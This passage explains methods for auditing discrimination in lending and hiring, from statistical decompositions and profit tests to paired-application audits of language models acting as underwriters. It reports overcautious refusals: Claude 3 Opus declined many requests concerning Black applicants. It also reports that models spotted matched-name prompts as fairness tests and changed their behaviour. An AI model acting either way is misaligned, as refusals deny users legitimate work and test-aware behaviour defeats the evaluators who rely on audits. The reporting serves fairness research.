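Rajamanickam had more detailed financial data and studied differences between groups. The data covered 89,465 applications from 2022 for conventional home-purchase loans in New York State, 82,721 from white applicants and 6,744 from Black applicants. Lenders denied 9.5% of the white applicants and 17.0% of the Black applicants. Rajamanickam divides this gap into a part that arises through differences in applicants' finances and a part that remains when finances are equal.

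An invented example with two kinds of finances shows the arithmetic:

| | Strong finances | Weak finances | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of white applicants | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Share of Black applicants | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| White applicants denied | 5% | 30% | 10.0% |
| Black applicants denied | 7% | 34% | 17.8% |

Write $d_W(m)$ and $d_B(m)$ for the denial rates of white and Black applicants with finances $m$, and $P_W(m)$ and $P_B(m)$ for the shares of each group with those finances. Then

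$$\text{direct} = \sum_m \big[d_B(m) - d_W(m)\big] P_W(m), \qquad \text{indirect} = \sum_m d_B(m)\big[P_B(m) - P_W(m)\big].$$

The direct part is the effect of changing only race when everyone has the white applicants' mix of finances: $0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 4 = 2.4$ points. The indirect part is the effect of switching to the Black applicants' mix while keeping the Black applicants' denial rates: $0.2 \times 34 - 0.2 \times 7 = 5.4$ points. They add up to the 7.8-point gap. Rajamanickam uses the same decomposition with four financial mediators, comparing applicants from similar neighbourhoods.

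On a sample of 30,000 applications, the estimated gap was 7.9 points (against 7.5 in the full data). About 77% of it, or 6.1 points, ran through finances. Debt-to-income ratio was the largest route, at 2.4 points, followed by credit score at 1.6, income at 1.4 and loan-to-value ratio at 0.7. The remaining 23%, or 1.9 points, is the direct part, which Rajamanickam reads as a lower bound on direct discrimination. That reading has three stated assumptions:

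- Among applicants from similar neighbourhoods, no unmeasured cause of finances or denials is associated with race, unless race itself produced it.
- Every kind of neighbourhood in the data has both Black and white applicants.
- Worse finances never make a denial less likely, for any applicant.

These are not enough, because the proof treats the denial rate among people who have a certain debt ratio as the rate that would result from giving people that ratio. This is valid only if no hidden factors affect both finances and denials, yet Rajamanickam says that the method allows such factors, including inherited wealth. Suppose that, among applicants with the same debt ratio, white applicants' parents are more often able to help with the deposit than Black applicants' parents, and the lender sees this. The resulting difference in denials will appear in the data as direct discrimination.

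The claim about a lower bound also fails in simple cases. Suppose half of all applicants come from wealthy families and would have low debts if they were white, while the other half would have high debts. Lenders approve everyone with low debts and deny everyone with high debts, except white applicants from wealthy families, whom they always approve. With the debts they would have if they were white, no applicants would face direct discrimination, so the true direct effect is zero. But the method assigns debts at random from the white distribution, so half of the wealthy applicants get high debts, and this produces a direct effect of 25 points. The supposed lower bound is therefore above the true value, even though worse finances never help anyone. Without hidden factors like family wealth, the direct part would equal the true direct effect, and no bound would be needed.

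Public HMDA data do not contain credit scores, so Rajamanickam estimated them from the interest rate for approved loans and from the lender's stated reason for denied ones. This raises a further doubt, because the estimates depend partly on the decisions they are used to explain. If a lender denied a Black applicant because of race and gave "credit history" as the reason, the method would record a low credit score and count some of the direct discrimination as indirect.

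Even if the assumptions hold, the 95% interval for the direct part runs from 0.1 to 3.6 points, or about 1% to 46% of the gap. Rajamanickam also calculates the E-value, which is how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain away the estimate. For a risk ratio of $R$, the E-value is $R + \sqrt{R(R-1)}$. Adding 1.9 points to the white denial rate multiplies it by about 1.2, which gives an E-value of about 1.7. A factor that was 1.7 times as common among Black applicants and multiplied the risk of denial by 1.7 could be enough. Rajamanickam regards values well above 2 as robust.

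The split also depends on which variables the researcher has. In Louisiana, the recorded features explained about a quarter of the average privilege score, whereas in New York State they explained three-quarters of the gap. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the places, loans and methods differ, but the New York analysis also had more financial variables that could explain the gap. A direct effect of 1.9 points would mean 19 extra denials per 1,000 applicants, but it would not identify which applicants were affected.

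### Testing prices by their profits

Coots and colleagues had every variable that a large online lender used in its model, as well as borrowers' monthly repayments. They studied 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019, all approved and priced without human involvement. Their test goes back to the economist Gary Becker. If a lender sets interest rates that accurately reflect risk, its loans should be about equally profitable in every group. If loans to women earn more than loans to men, the lender has charged women too much for the risk they pose.

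They measured profit as an internal rate of return, the rate $r$ at which a loan's repayments are worth exactly what the lender paid out:

$$L = \sum_t \frac{c_t}{(1+r)^t},$$

where $L$ is the amount lent and $c_t$ is the payment in month $t$. They added up the payments for each group before solving for $r$, and converted the result to an annual rate. Loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3% and 8.8% a year, and loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%. Loans to women earned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%. So, relative to risk, the lender's prices favoured men and Black borrowers.

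Profit is a better guide to discrimination than default rates. Suppose a lender estimates every applicant's risk of default perfectly and approves everyone whose risk is below 10%. One group's approved borrowers might average a risk of 3% and another's 6%, because more people in the second group are close to the limit. The groups would then default at different rates even though the lender held them to the same standard. Economists call this problem inframarginality. If loan prices reflect risk, profits should not differ between the groups for this reason.

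Coots and colleagues tested two explanations other than discrimination for the lower profits on loans to Black borrowers and men. The first was that the lender sought different returns depending on risk. It did set higher targets for riskier loans, but Black borrowers and men were among the riskiest groups and had some of the highest targets, so their loans should have earned slightly more. The second was that these borrowers shop around more and accept only good offers. Coots and colleagues used applications from 2021 to 2023 to estimate what the lender would have earned if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first requested. Loans to the same groups were still less profitable under this estimate.

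The likeliest explanation is that the lender misjudged risk because its model left out race and gender. Suppose women and men submit identical applications, but 8% of the women and 12% of the men will default. If there are equal numbers of each, a model without gender correctly predicts 10% for the whole pool and is wrong about both groups. Say the loans last a year, a defaulter repays nothing, and the lender wants to earn 8%:

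| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| True default rate | 8% | 12% |
| Predicted default rate | 10% | 10% |
| Interest charged | 20% | 20% |
| Lender's return | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| Interest that would earn 8% | 17.4% | 22.7% |

The error arises whenever groups differ in risk for reasons the application does not capture. Coots and colleagues mention, for example, that people may differ in how much help they can get from family and friends when money is short.

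The lender withheld its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a substitute on the same variables. Without race and gender as inputs, the substitute underestimated Black borrowers' risk and overestimated women's. The lender's interest rates showed the same pattern, with Black borrowers defaulting more often than white borrowers at a given rate, and women less often than men.

Adding race and gender to the substitute corrected the errors. Coots and colleagues estimate that a lender using such a model would raise its approval rate for women by 1.5 percentage points, lower it for Black applicants by 3 points, and raise Black borrowers' average interest rate by 0.8 points. American lenders may not use race or gender in this way, and leaving them out satisfies one idea of fairness but conflicts with another.

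None of this evidence shows which individual women the lender overcharged. In the toy example, a woman who repays earns the lender 20% and a woman who defaults loses it the whole loan, but the lender charged both the same excessive rate. The difference in returns mostly reflects what happened after the loan began. Some women may also have been riskier than the average man with the same application, in which case the lender charged them too little.

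More accurate predictions might in principle show which borrowers overpaid, but the audit's predictions were weak. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who did not, the substitute model rated the defaulter as riskier about two-thirds of the time, compared with half for guessing. Adding race and gender made the model's averages for groups more accurate but raised this figure only from 0.665 to 0.667.

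The platform could not ask borrowers about race or sex, so it estimated race from surnames and places of residence, and gender from first names. The audit counted a borrower with a 60% estimated probability of being Black as 0.6 of a Black borrower. It also measured profits, which exist only for loans that were made, so it could not detect discrimination against people who never got a loan. Coots and colleagues point out that a lender could refuse some minority applicants at random, price everyone else's loans fairly, and still pass the audit.

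These results do not contradict the privilege scores, in which non-white applicants lost out, because the two methods use different standards. The profit test takes a borrower's actual risk as given, whereas the fair world removes the effects of race on that risk. Suppose a Black borrower pays 18%, her actual risk would justify 20%, and she would have paid 12% in the fair world. She is favoured by two points under the profit test but harmed by six under the fair-world comparison.

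### Ranking a model's mistakes

An auditor can also look at where a model makes its worst mistakes. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (Atif and Giudici, 2026) compares groups by the size of the model's prediction errors. When a model gives an applicant a 10% chance of denial, the error is 0.9 if the lender denies her and 0.1 if the lender approves her. Unlike approval rates, these errors don't require a cutoff, because they are calculated from the predicted probabilities.

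To get their score, Atif and Giudici rank everybody's errors from smallest to largest. Moving up the ranking, they add up the share of the total error that belongs to each group. A small group's curve would end well below a large group's, so they top up each curve evenly until it reaches 1. Writing $\tilde E_g(t)$ and $\tilde E_h(t)$ for the two curves at a fraction $t$ of the ranking, rank graduation fairness is

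$$\text{RGF} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \big|\tilde E_g(t) - \tilde E_h(t)\big|}{\sum_t \big|L^c(t) - L(t)\big|}.$$

The denominator measures how unequal the errors are overall. $L$ adds up the errors starting from the smallest, and $L^c$ adds them up starting from the largest. A score of 1 means the groups' curves are identical.

The fairness score has a serious flaw when one group is small, because it can rise as predictions for that group get worse. Atif and Giudici show this in their own simulation of loan applicants, 10% of them from a minority. When they added random noise to the minority's predictions, the minority's average error under logistic regression rose from 0.05 to 0.11, but the fairness score also rose, from 0.59 to 0.72. This happens because a group with a tenth of the errors has a curve that consists almost entirely of the even top-up, so it is nearly straight, while the majority's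 curve bends. As the minority's errors grow, its curve bends more and becomes more like the majority's, which raises the score.

They therefore also use a test that corrects for group size. It subtracts the difference between the curves that unequal group sizes alone would produce, then shuffles the race labels 2,000 times to see how often chance produces a difference as large as the real one. In the simulation, this test detected the noise under all four types of model and gave no false positives.

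Atif and Giudici then applied both measures to 446,902 New York mortgage applications from 2017, about 9% of which came from the minority group. The four models' fairness scores ranged from 0.656 to 0.671, too close together to show much difference between the models. The test rejected equal treatment for every model at p = 0.0005, the lowest possible value with 2,000 shuffles. Fairness scores were lowest where the models' errors were largest.

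They also removed one variable at a time and retrained each model. Removing the purpose of the loan raised the fairness score most, from 0.67 to 0.75 for a random forest (a large collection of decision trees), which they count as an improvement. The corrected statistic, where a higher value means a larger difference between groups, suggests that fairness got worse. It rose in all four models, for example from 19 to 41 for the random forest and from 79 to 137 for logistic regression. The corrected statistic deserves more weight because the simulation showed that the uncorrected score can move in the wrong direction.

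The ranking does at least give each person a number, so an auditor could start with minority applicants whom lenders denied despite a low predicted chance of denial. Some of them will have had poor credit scores, which these data also lack. The method can miss victims of discrimination too, because it measures errors against the lenders' actual decisions. The models' inputs include the minority share of each neighbourhood's population. If lenders avoided neighbourhoods with a high minority share, a model could learn to predict those denials, and the people denied would have small errors. Atif and Giudici make no counterfactual claims about discrimination.

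They do report a result that shows how much a whole-sample figure can hide. Babaei and colleagues found that race seemed to have little influence on predicted mortgage denials overall but had a strong influence among applications for large loans. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within subgroups disappears or reverses when somebody combines them. Invented figures show how it can happen:

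| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Small loans approved | 450 of 500 (90%) | 680 of 800 (85%) |
| Large loans approved | 300 of 500 (60%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |
| All loans approved | 750 of 1,000 (75%) | 750 of 1,000 (75%) |

Black applicants are approved less often for both small and large loans, but overall approval rates match because more of them apply for small loans, which are easier to get. Agarwal and colleagues had earlier judged a random forest fairer than logistic regression on HMDA data, but Babaei and colleagues found both models unfair for large loans.

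Splitting the applicants by loan size narrows an auditor's search for individuals who lost a loan because of race. The lender refused 130 of those 200 Black applicants for large loans. If race caused the whole difference among large loans, at least 50 of the 130 lost a loan because of it. But loan size may be a mediator, and the split would then leave out part of the effect of race.

### From a statistical gap to a named applicant

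*Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market* (Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues, 2025) uses a confidential version of HMDA data that includes credit scores from 2018 onwards. The researchers, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and Stanford, studied about 212 million applications from 2004 to 2023 and linked 39 million of the resulting loans to repayment records. They calculated six group measures of fairness, which led to markedly different conclusions.

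Lenders denied Black applicants more often than white applicants throughout the period. Black borrowers also defaulted more often, with 8.3% falling at least 90 days behind within two years, compared with 2.3% of white borrowers. This gap does not show that lenders held Black applicants to a lower standard, because average default rates include borrowers who qualified easily, a problem known as inframarginality. Comparing standards requires looking at borrowers who barely qualified.

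Elzayn and colleagues found applicants close to the approval line by searching for pairs of nearly identical applications that probably came from the same person. They estimate that more than 92% of their matches are correct. A person approved by one lender and refused by another must have been close to the line. Among these marginal applicants, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, which is not what one would expect if lenders demanded more of Black applicants. The researchers caution that race-blind models of default may have underestimated Black borrowers' risk.

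A different comparison of repeat applicants points the other way. Among those who got a loan and did not default, Black borrowers were 6 percentage points less likely than white borrowers to have had all their applications approved. In other words, people who turned out to be creditworthy were more likely to meet with a refusal along the way if they were Black. (Anyone whom every lender refused is missing from this figure.)

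Each matched pair compares two lenders' decisions on the same person, which shows whose applications could have gone either way. Race is most likely to have changed the decision in those cases, and bank examiners look for them too. The pairs do not show what either lender would have done had the person been of another race.

Examiners work with a lender's own files, so they can see what public datasets leave out. The *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures* (2009), issued jointly by the five federal agencies then supervising banks, savings institutions and credit unions, tells examiners to choose, by judgement, "only those denied and approved applications which constitute marginal transactions". According to BankersOnline, a trade website, examiners pick the most qualified of the denied applicants from the group they are concerned about. They then compare these applicants' files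 with those of applicants from the other group.

This is comparative file review, which uses the records of real applicants. The compliance firm RATA Associates stresses in *Comparative File Review vs Matched-Pair Testing* (2026) that it is a different method from matched-pair testing. The procedures give file review and statistical analysis as the two ways to compare groups.

Suppose Ruth had applied to a bank whose loan officers may override the score. Her score was 68, the cutoff was 70, and the officer refused her. The examiner finds that the same officer approved a man with a score of 66, whose file contains a letter explaining an old missed payment. Ruth had missed a payment too, but nobody asked her for a letter. The examiner can now connect the statistical gap to a named applicant and a specific difference in treatment, which the bank has to explain.

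The bank may respond, for instance, that the officer made an exception for the man because he was a long-standing customer. The examiner can then check whether the officer did the same for women who were long-standing customers. The OCC's *Fair Lending* handbook (2023) has appendices on identifying marginal transactions, on credit score overrides and on evaluating a bank's response to this kind of evidence.

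One such pair could still be a coincidence, because inconsistent officers will sometimes refuse a woman and approve a weaker man, and sometimes do the reverse. If the examiner finds 12 pairs in which the woman was treated worse and 11 in which the man was, Ruth's treatment was unfair, but her gender probably had little to do with it. If the numbers are 12 and 1, gender becomes the more likely explanation, though one or two of the 12 may still be accidents. The FDIC's examination manual lets examiners review a smaller sample when a bank has good preventive measures, which saves work but makes a pattern harder to see.

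File review works best where people have discretion. Ruth's original lender applied one formula to everybody, so it would also have refused any man of her age with the same savings. An examiner could still question how much weight the formula gives to savings, but comparing two files would not give them a reason to.

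## Experiments with paired applications

Experimenters can create matching applications, whereas examiners have to find similar applicants in a lender's files. In a correspondence experiment, researchers send a lender two applications or enquiries that match except for a signal of race or gender, usually the name, and compare the answers. In paired testing, two people with matching stories visit or telephone the lender. Researchers control what the lender learns about the applicants in both methods, so an unrecorded credit score cannot explain a difference in the answers, although it can explain a difference found in mortgage records.

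Two identical letters would make a loan officer suspicious, so researchers vary the wording slightly. They decide at random which letter carries which name and which arrives first, so that differences in wording and order don't consistently favour one name. In experiments on human lenders, researchers usually send only enquiries, because lying on an American loan application is a crime. Software can be tested with complete applications from hypothetical borrowers, as an advocacy group did at the online lender Upstart.

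### Enquiries to loan officers

Hanson, Hawley and colleagues (2016), in *Discrimination in Mortgage Lending*, emailed American mortgage loan originators to ask for information about loans. They varied the client's credit score and the race that the client's name suggested. The share of originators who answered only the white client was 1.8 percentage points larger than the share who answered only the Black client, a difference known as net discrimination. Originators also gave white clients more details and were more likely to send them a follow-up message. A Black name reduced the chance of a reply by as much as a credit score 71 points lower.

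The 1.8% is a net figure, so it does not measure how many originators discriminate. Counting every originator who answered only the white client would not measure this either, because people miss emails for many reasons.

Suppose 90% of loan officers ignore race and answer 60% of all enquiries. The other 10% answer 60% of enquiries from white clients and 20% of those from Black clients. Each officer receives one enquiry from a white client and one from a Black client. A fair officer has a $0.6 \times 0.4 = 24\%$ chance of answering only the white client, and a discriminating officer has a $0.6 \times 0.8 = 48\%$ chance. Out of 1,000 officers, 216 fair ones and 48 discriminating ones will answer only the white client. An officer who does so therefore has an 18% chance of being a discriminator.

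Repeating the test helps, because each further pair with the same result doubles the odds that the officer discriminates:

| Pairs sent | Chance that an officer who answered every white client and no Black client discriminates | Share of discriminating officers who show this pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 48% |
| 2 | 31% | 23% |
| 4 | 64% | 5% |
| 8 | 97% | 0.3% |

An investigator who insists on a perfect pattern over eight pairs will rarely accuse a fair officer, but will miss almost all the officers who discriminate. Counting how many clients of each race get an answer works better. Over 20 pairs, a discriminating officer would answer about 12 white clients and 4 Black ones, and a fair officer would produce a gap that large in favour of white clients less than 1% of the time. But few officers would fail to notice 40 similar enquiries.

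### Inferring who discriminates

The percentages in the table depend on the assumption that 10% of officers discriminate, but a real investigator would not know that share. Kline and Walters (2021), in *Reasonable Doubt*, showed how to learn about it from the experiment itself. They studied employers, but the method works for any decision-makers who each receive several applications.

Let $p_w$ and $p_b$ be one officer's chances of answering a white and a Black client. Each officer gets two enquiries from each group and answers each one independently. The share of officers who answer both white clients is then the average of $p_w^2$. The share who answer both Black clients is the average of $p_b^2$, and the share who answer a given white client and a given Black client is the average of $p_w p_b$. Together these give the average squared gap:

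$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p_w - p_b)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}[p_w^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[p_w p_b] + \mathbb{E}[p_b^2].$$

In the example, this is $0.360 - 2 \times 0.336 + 0.328 = 0.016$. The average gap is 4 points, and if every officer had that gap, the result would be only 0.0016. The larger figure shows that officers differ, with some discriminating much more than the average. An experiment that sends each officer only one pair can't show this, because no officer handles two clients of the same race.

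Kline and Walters then considered every distribution of $p_w$ and $p_b$ that fits the data to find the smallest possible share of jobs that discriminate. In one experiment with racially distinctive names, at least 85% of the jobs that contacted both white applicants and neither Black applicant discriminated. Under a simpler model with two types of employer, they estimated that 17% discriminated by race. Sending ten applications to each job would detect 7% to 10% of the discriminating jobs, with a false-accusation rate below 0.2%.

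Nobody can observe what Ruth's savings would be if she were a man, but an employer can respond to applicants of both races, so researchers can estimate its callback rate for each. The 85% figure describes how those employers behaved and does not show whether any real applicant lost a job because of race.

### When one pair is enough

A scoring formula gives the same file the same score every time. Suppose a lender's formula adds 8 points for men, and it refuses a woman who scored 65 when the cutoff was 70. The auditor changes her gender, runs the file again and gets 73. That single pair proves that the gender entry decided her case, with no need for a significance test. It doesn't follow that gender decided anyone else's case, since a woman who scored 75 would be approved either way. (If gender is not in the formula at all, the test is empty.)

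A language model may approve a file once and refuse the same file the next time, because it writes its answer one piece at a time and usually draws each piece at random from a set of probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. A single difference between paired applications could therefore be due to chance, as it could with a loan officer. But a model has no memory of earlier requests when each is made in a new session, so an auditor can submit the same file hundreds of times.

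Suppose a model approves a file 55% of the time under a white name and 45% of the time under a Black name. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs about

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{0.55 \times 0.45 + 0.45 \times 0.55}{0.10^2} \approx 390$$

answers to each version. A difference of one point would take about a hundred times as many. With enough answers, the auditor learns both approval rates for that exact file, which is impossible with a busy human. But the lender asked the model only once. By the bounds given earlier for group averages, the chance that the name explains a particular refusal is still anywhere between 18% and 100%.

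An auditor who can read the model's raw scores may not need to sample its answers. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a mortgage audit that varies applicants' names, records the decision margin, the difference between the raw scores the model gives to its two possible answers. If $M$ is the margin in favour of approval and the model draws between only those two answers at the standard temperature, the chance of approval is $1/(1 + e^{-M})$. An applicant with a margin of 3 has a 95% chance of approval, and one with a margin of 0.5 has a 62% chance. A model that always picks the more likely answer would approve both, so comparing decisions alone would miss the difference.

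Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always pick the most likely next piece of text, but doesn't guarantee identical answers. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found that two of the services they used added randomness they could not control. Hardware can also change the answers. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, ran a fixed 4-billion-parameter model on 204,204 records from four tasks, including mortgage lending. Switching to a faster, less precise form of arithmetic changed 41 decisions on one graphics processor and 39 on another, but only about 22 people were affected on both. With strict 32-bit arithmetic, no decision changed on any of three processors.

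The changes in arithmetic altered none of the group verdicts in Zhang and Chu's main tests, so a group audit could ignore them. They matter in an audit of one applicant because her decision might be one of the 41 that changed. The auditor needs to run both applications in a pair on the same hardware with the same settings, and should rerun any decision that differs between them before attributing the difference to the name.

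Noise can also mislead an auditor who compares several groups at once. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) test models on hiring, lending and medical triage in *AgentFairBench*. They use six versions of each profile, with names that suggest white, Black or Hispanic men and women. In an earlier draft, they compared the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores with the gap between two runs of an identical profile. The first gap was about 2.4 times as large as the second, which they took as evidence of substantial disparity.

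But the highest and lowest of six random draws are usually farther apart than those of two. For draws from a bell curve, the expected gap is 2.53 standard deviations with six draws and 1.13 with two, so the ratio would be about 2.25 even if the names had no effect. After correcting for this, Morla and colleagues found a small but consistent effect of names in four sets of hiring tests. The names suggesting white men scored lowest in all four.

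### Language models as underwriters

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took 1,000 real mortgage applications from the 2022 HMDA data. They made six versions of each, describing the applicant as Black or white with a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. In April 2024 they asked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, whether to approve each loan and what interest rate to charge. They analysed the 6,000 answers with the regression

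$$y_{im} = \beta_C\,\text{CreditScore}_{im} + \beta_B\,\text{Black}_{im} + \phi_i + u_{im},$$

where $y_{im}$ is the answer for version $m$ of loan $i$, and $u_{im}$ is an error term. The constant $\phi_i$ absorbs everything that the six versions of a loan have in common, so $\beta_B$ measures the effect of the racial label alone.

They also ran the experiment with weaker signals of race, and with an instruction to "use no bias". The table gives the difference between Black and white applicants, or between cities with large and small Black populations:

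| Signal of race | Approval rate (points) | Interest rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated | −8.5 | +0.35 |
| Name | −1.3 | +0.10 |
| City | −0.3 (not significant) | +0.06 |
| Race stated, with "use no bias" | about 0 | +0.14 |

Stating that an applicant was Black lowered the approval rate as much as taking 120 points off a white applicant's credit score. The approval gap was larger for weaker applicants, reaching 13.3 percentage points at a credit score of 654. At that score, a Black applicant with an average-sized mortgage would pay about $35,000 more in interest over 30 years than a white applicant. Applicants aged 70 were approved slightly less often than those aged 30 and were charged more, but there was no significant difference between men and women.

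The model had to choose rates in half-point steps, so no single pair of applications could differ by exactly the average of 0.35 points. The average would be the same if 70% of Black applicants paid half a point more or if 35% paid a full point more, with the rest paying the same in either case. An auditor interested in individuals would need to look at the difference within each pair.

Bowen and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and all of them suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants than for white ones. Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer for nearly all white applicants but only 74% of Black applicants. It often declined on the grounds that lending decisions should not depend on race. If a lender used such a model, these refusals could put Black applicants at a disadvantage, for example by delaying their applications.

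The higher rates might be defensible if Black borrowers were riskier. In conference slides on the same study, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 real loans with known credit scores and repayment records. With credit score, debt and loan-to-value ratio held constant, the model charged Black borrowers 0.43 points more when it was given their race. When it wasn't, the difference was 0.06 points, which was not statistically significant. Black borrowers were not significantly more likely to fall behind on payments, but the estimate was too imprecise to show whether they were riskier. Its 95% interval runs from about 7 percentage points less likely to 9 points more likely.

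American lenders would not normally put an applicant's race in the prompt, but they might include the neighbourhood. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, built 8,373 pairs from mortgage applications that real lenders had denied in 2023. In each pair, one version kept the original neighbourhood, which had a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. The other moved the applicant to a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. The prompt stated the neighbourhood's minority percentage.

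Three of the four small open models tested, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters, denied the minority-neighbourhood version of an application significantly more often than the white-neighbourhood version. The largest gap was in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the Hispanic-neighbourhood versions and 34.0% of the white-neighbourhood ones. The gaps might be smaller among ordinary applicants, since every file in the study came from someone a lender had turned down. The prompts also left out credit scores, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood.

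The fourth model, Mistral-7B, denied both versions at almost the same rate but gave different reasons. In New York pairs comparing Hispanic and white neighbourhoods where it denied both versions, it cited "other" for 51.3% of the Hispanic-neighbourhood versions and 7.7% of the white-neighbourhood ones, a reason that gives applicants little to act on. A finance-specialised Llama model cited credit history more often for some minority neighbourhoods, though the prompt contained no credit history. An audit of approvals alone would miss both patterns.

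Asking the models to be fair had mixed results. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore neighbourhood demographics cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points. Telling it to act as a fair lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. For Qwen2.5-7B, an instruction to comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act raised the gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points. In Bowen and colleagues' experiment, a similar legal instruction had reduced GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap by about 70%. A lender therefore can't assume that a prompt that worked on one model will work on another. (Agarwal and colleagues did not use the chat format on which the models were trained, which may have weakened the instructions.)

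Newer and larger models appear to discriminate less, at least when a name is the only signal of an applicant's group. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They put 40 pairs of first names and surnames on each of 12 profiles in hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked four applicants at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests.

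In lending, the models approved 56% of applications, with no significant difference between groups. They rated Black applicants 0.045 points higher than white applicants, a difference that would have been significant if it had been the only one tested. The ranking test could reliably detect a difference of 0.13 places, so it was too weak to reliably detect a penalty of 0.067, the size reported in an earlier study of charitable aid.

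These results leave open whether the effects Bowen and colleagues found persist in the newer models. Most of those effects came from stating race outright, while Vohra and Ravikiran varied only names. They also didn't ask the models for interest rates, where the older models' differences were most consistent. Running the older experiment on the newer models would test this directly.

Models may also detect that they are being tested. When four applications were identical except for the names, the models described the request as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, and they always ranked the applicants equally. When the applications also differed in quality, the models identified a test only 2% of the time. An audit that presents matching applications side by side may therefore measure only how a model behaves when it detects a test.

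Vohra and Ravikiran also found an error in one of their own hiring tests. Black names appeared to lower ratings by 0.32 points, but the difference shrank to 0.01 in comparisons of names on the same applications. A fixed schedule had given each application only some of the names, and Black names ended up on weaker applications more often than white names did. This broke the matching that the experiment depends on.

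### Two audits of hiring software

Two 2026 studies of hiring software show how the measure an audit uses affects what it finds about individuals. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* trained a model on the Adult dataset of American census records, treating an income above $50,000 as selection. The audit then reset each person's sex, race and age group to a common baseline to measure how many points these attributes had added to or subtracted from their score. On average, the attributes added 7.49 points for men and subtracted 7.95 for women, a gap of 15.44 points. The model's selection rate was also 17.0 percentage points higher for men.

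The study presents this as evidence that the individual shifts add up to the group disparity. The shifts and the disparity do have the same direction, but their similar size is partly a coincidence. In the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, the average shift was −1.21 points for Black defendants and zero for white defendants, while the gap in favourable outcomes was 27.2 percentage points. Most of that gap came through features that the audit did not change, such as prior offences.

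The 15.44-point gap does not measure the effect of sex alone. If the baseline is male, resetting a man's sex cannot change his score, so the men's +7.49 must come from race or age. Age is the likelier source. The audit counts people over 40 as disadvantaged and resets them to the younger group, which would lower their scores because older people tend to earn more. Isolating the effect of sex would require changing only sex.

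Resetting all three attributes to baseline changed 8.0% of decisions, but only 0.9% of people were refused and would have been selected after the reset. The study reports that reviewing the 5% of cases with the largest shifts would find 55% of these people, while reviewing by group membership would find 6%. But an auditor who has run every file twice already has a complete list of the changed decisions, so ranking them by shift is useful mainly for deciding which to review first.

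In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) tested how changing candidates' personal details affected their rankings. They used language models to write résumés for 100 candidates for each of five jobs, then rewrote them with nine combinations of gender, age, home location, language and disability. Software scored each résumé from 0 to 1 on how closely it matched the job and ranked the candidates by score. The average score rose by only 0.0013 to 0.0074, depending on the combination, but candidates moved by an average of 4.3 to 5.3 places.

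Small changes in score can move people several places when many candidates have similar scores. If four candidates score 0.710, 0.712, 0.714 and 0.716, adding 0.007 to the lowest score moves that candidate from last to first. Rises and falls in rank always cancel out within a list, so Yashwant and colleagues averaged the size of each move, ignoring its direction. For each combination, between one and two of the top ten candidates for a job typically lost their place.

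These moves are weak evidence of discrimination. Each list contained only candidates with the same combination of characteristics, so older women competed only with other older women. If the software had taken 0.1 off every older woman's score, their order would not have changed. The moves show that the same treatment affected candidates' scores differently, perhaps because the rewriting changed more than intended. The experiment was run only once, so it doesn't show how far candidates would move if a language model rewrote their résumés without changing any characteristic.

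If a lender uses a fixed cutoff, an applicant's changed score is enough to tell whether they would have been approved. A lender that funds only the top 100 applications has to rank the whole list again, because each applicant's place also depends on everyone else's scores.

### Whether race can be changed on its own

These experiments all change a signal of race or gender and keep the rest of the application the same. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*, the legal scholar Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that this approach rests on a misunderstanding of race. On her view, race is a social category, made up partly of how a society treats people and what it takes their race to mean, so it can't be switched while everything else about a person stays the same.

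She objects to defining discrimination as the causal effect of race, though she doesn't deny that it exists or that people can detect it. To design an experiment, researchers must decide which details signal race and which to hold constant, and that requires a view of what race is and what treatment would be wrong. In the mortgage experiments, for example, Agarwal and colleagues treat the neighbourhood as the signal of race, while an experiment that varies only names would hold the neighbourhood constant.

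Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) extend the argument to causal graphs in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* An arrow from gender to savings treats them as separate things, one of which affects the other. But some features in such graphs may be part of what it means to be a woman in a particular society. Similarly, having three sides is part of being a triangle rather than an effect of it, so nobody could change one and leave the other alone. If gender and its supposed effects are related in this way, the graph describes them wrongly.

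Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, doubt that statements such as "Ruth would have got the loan if she had been a man" usually have a clear truth value, because someone must first specify what else about her life would have been different. They recommend caution and want researchers to state explicitly what they take a social category to be. Ruth's gap is 0, 8 or 12 points under different comparisons, so the result can depend heavily on these assumptions.

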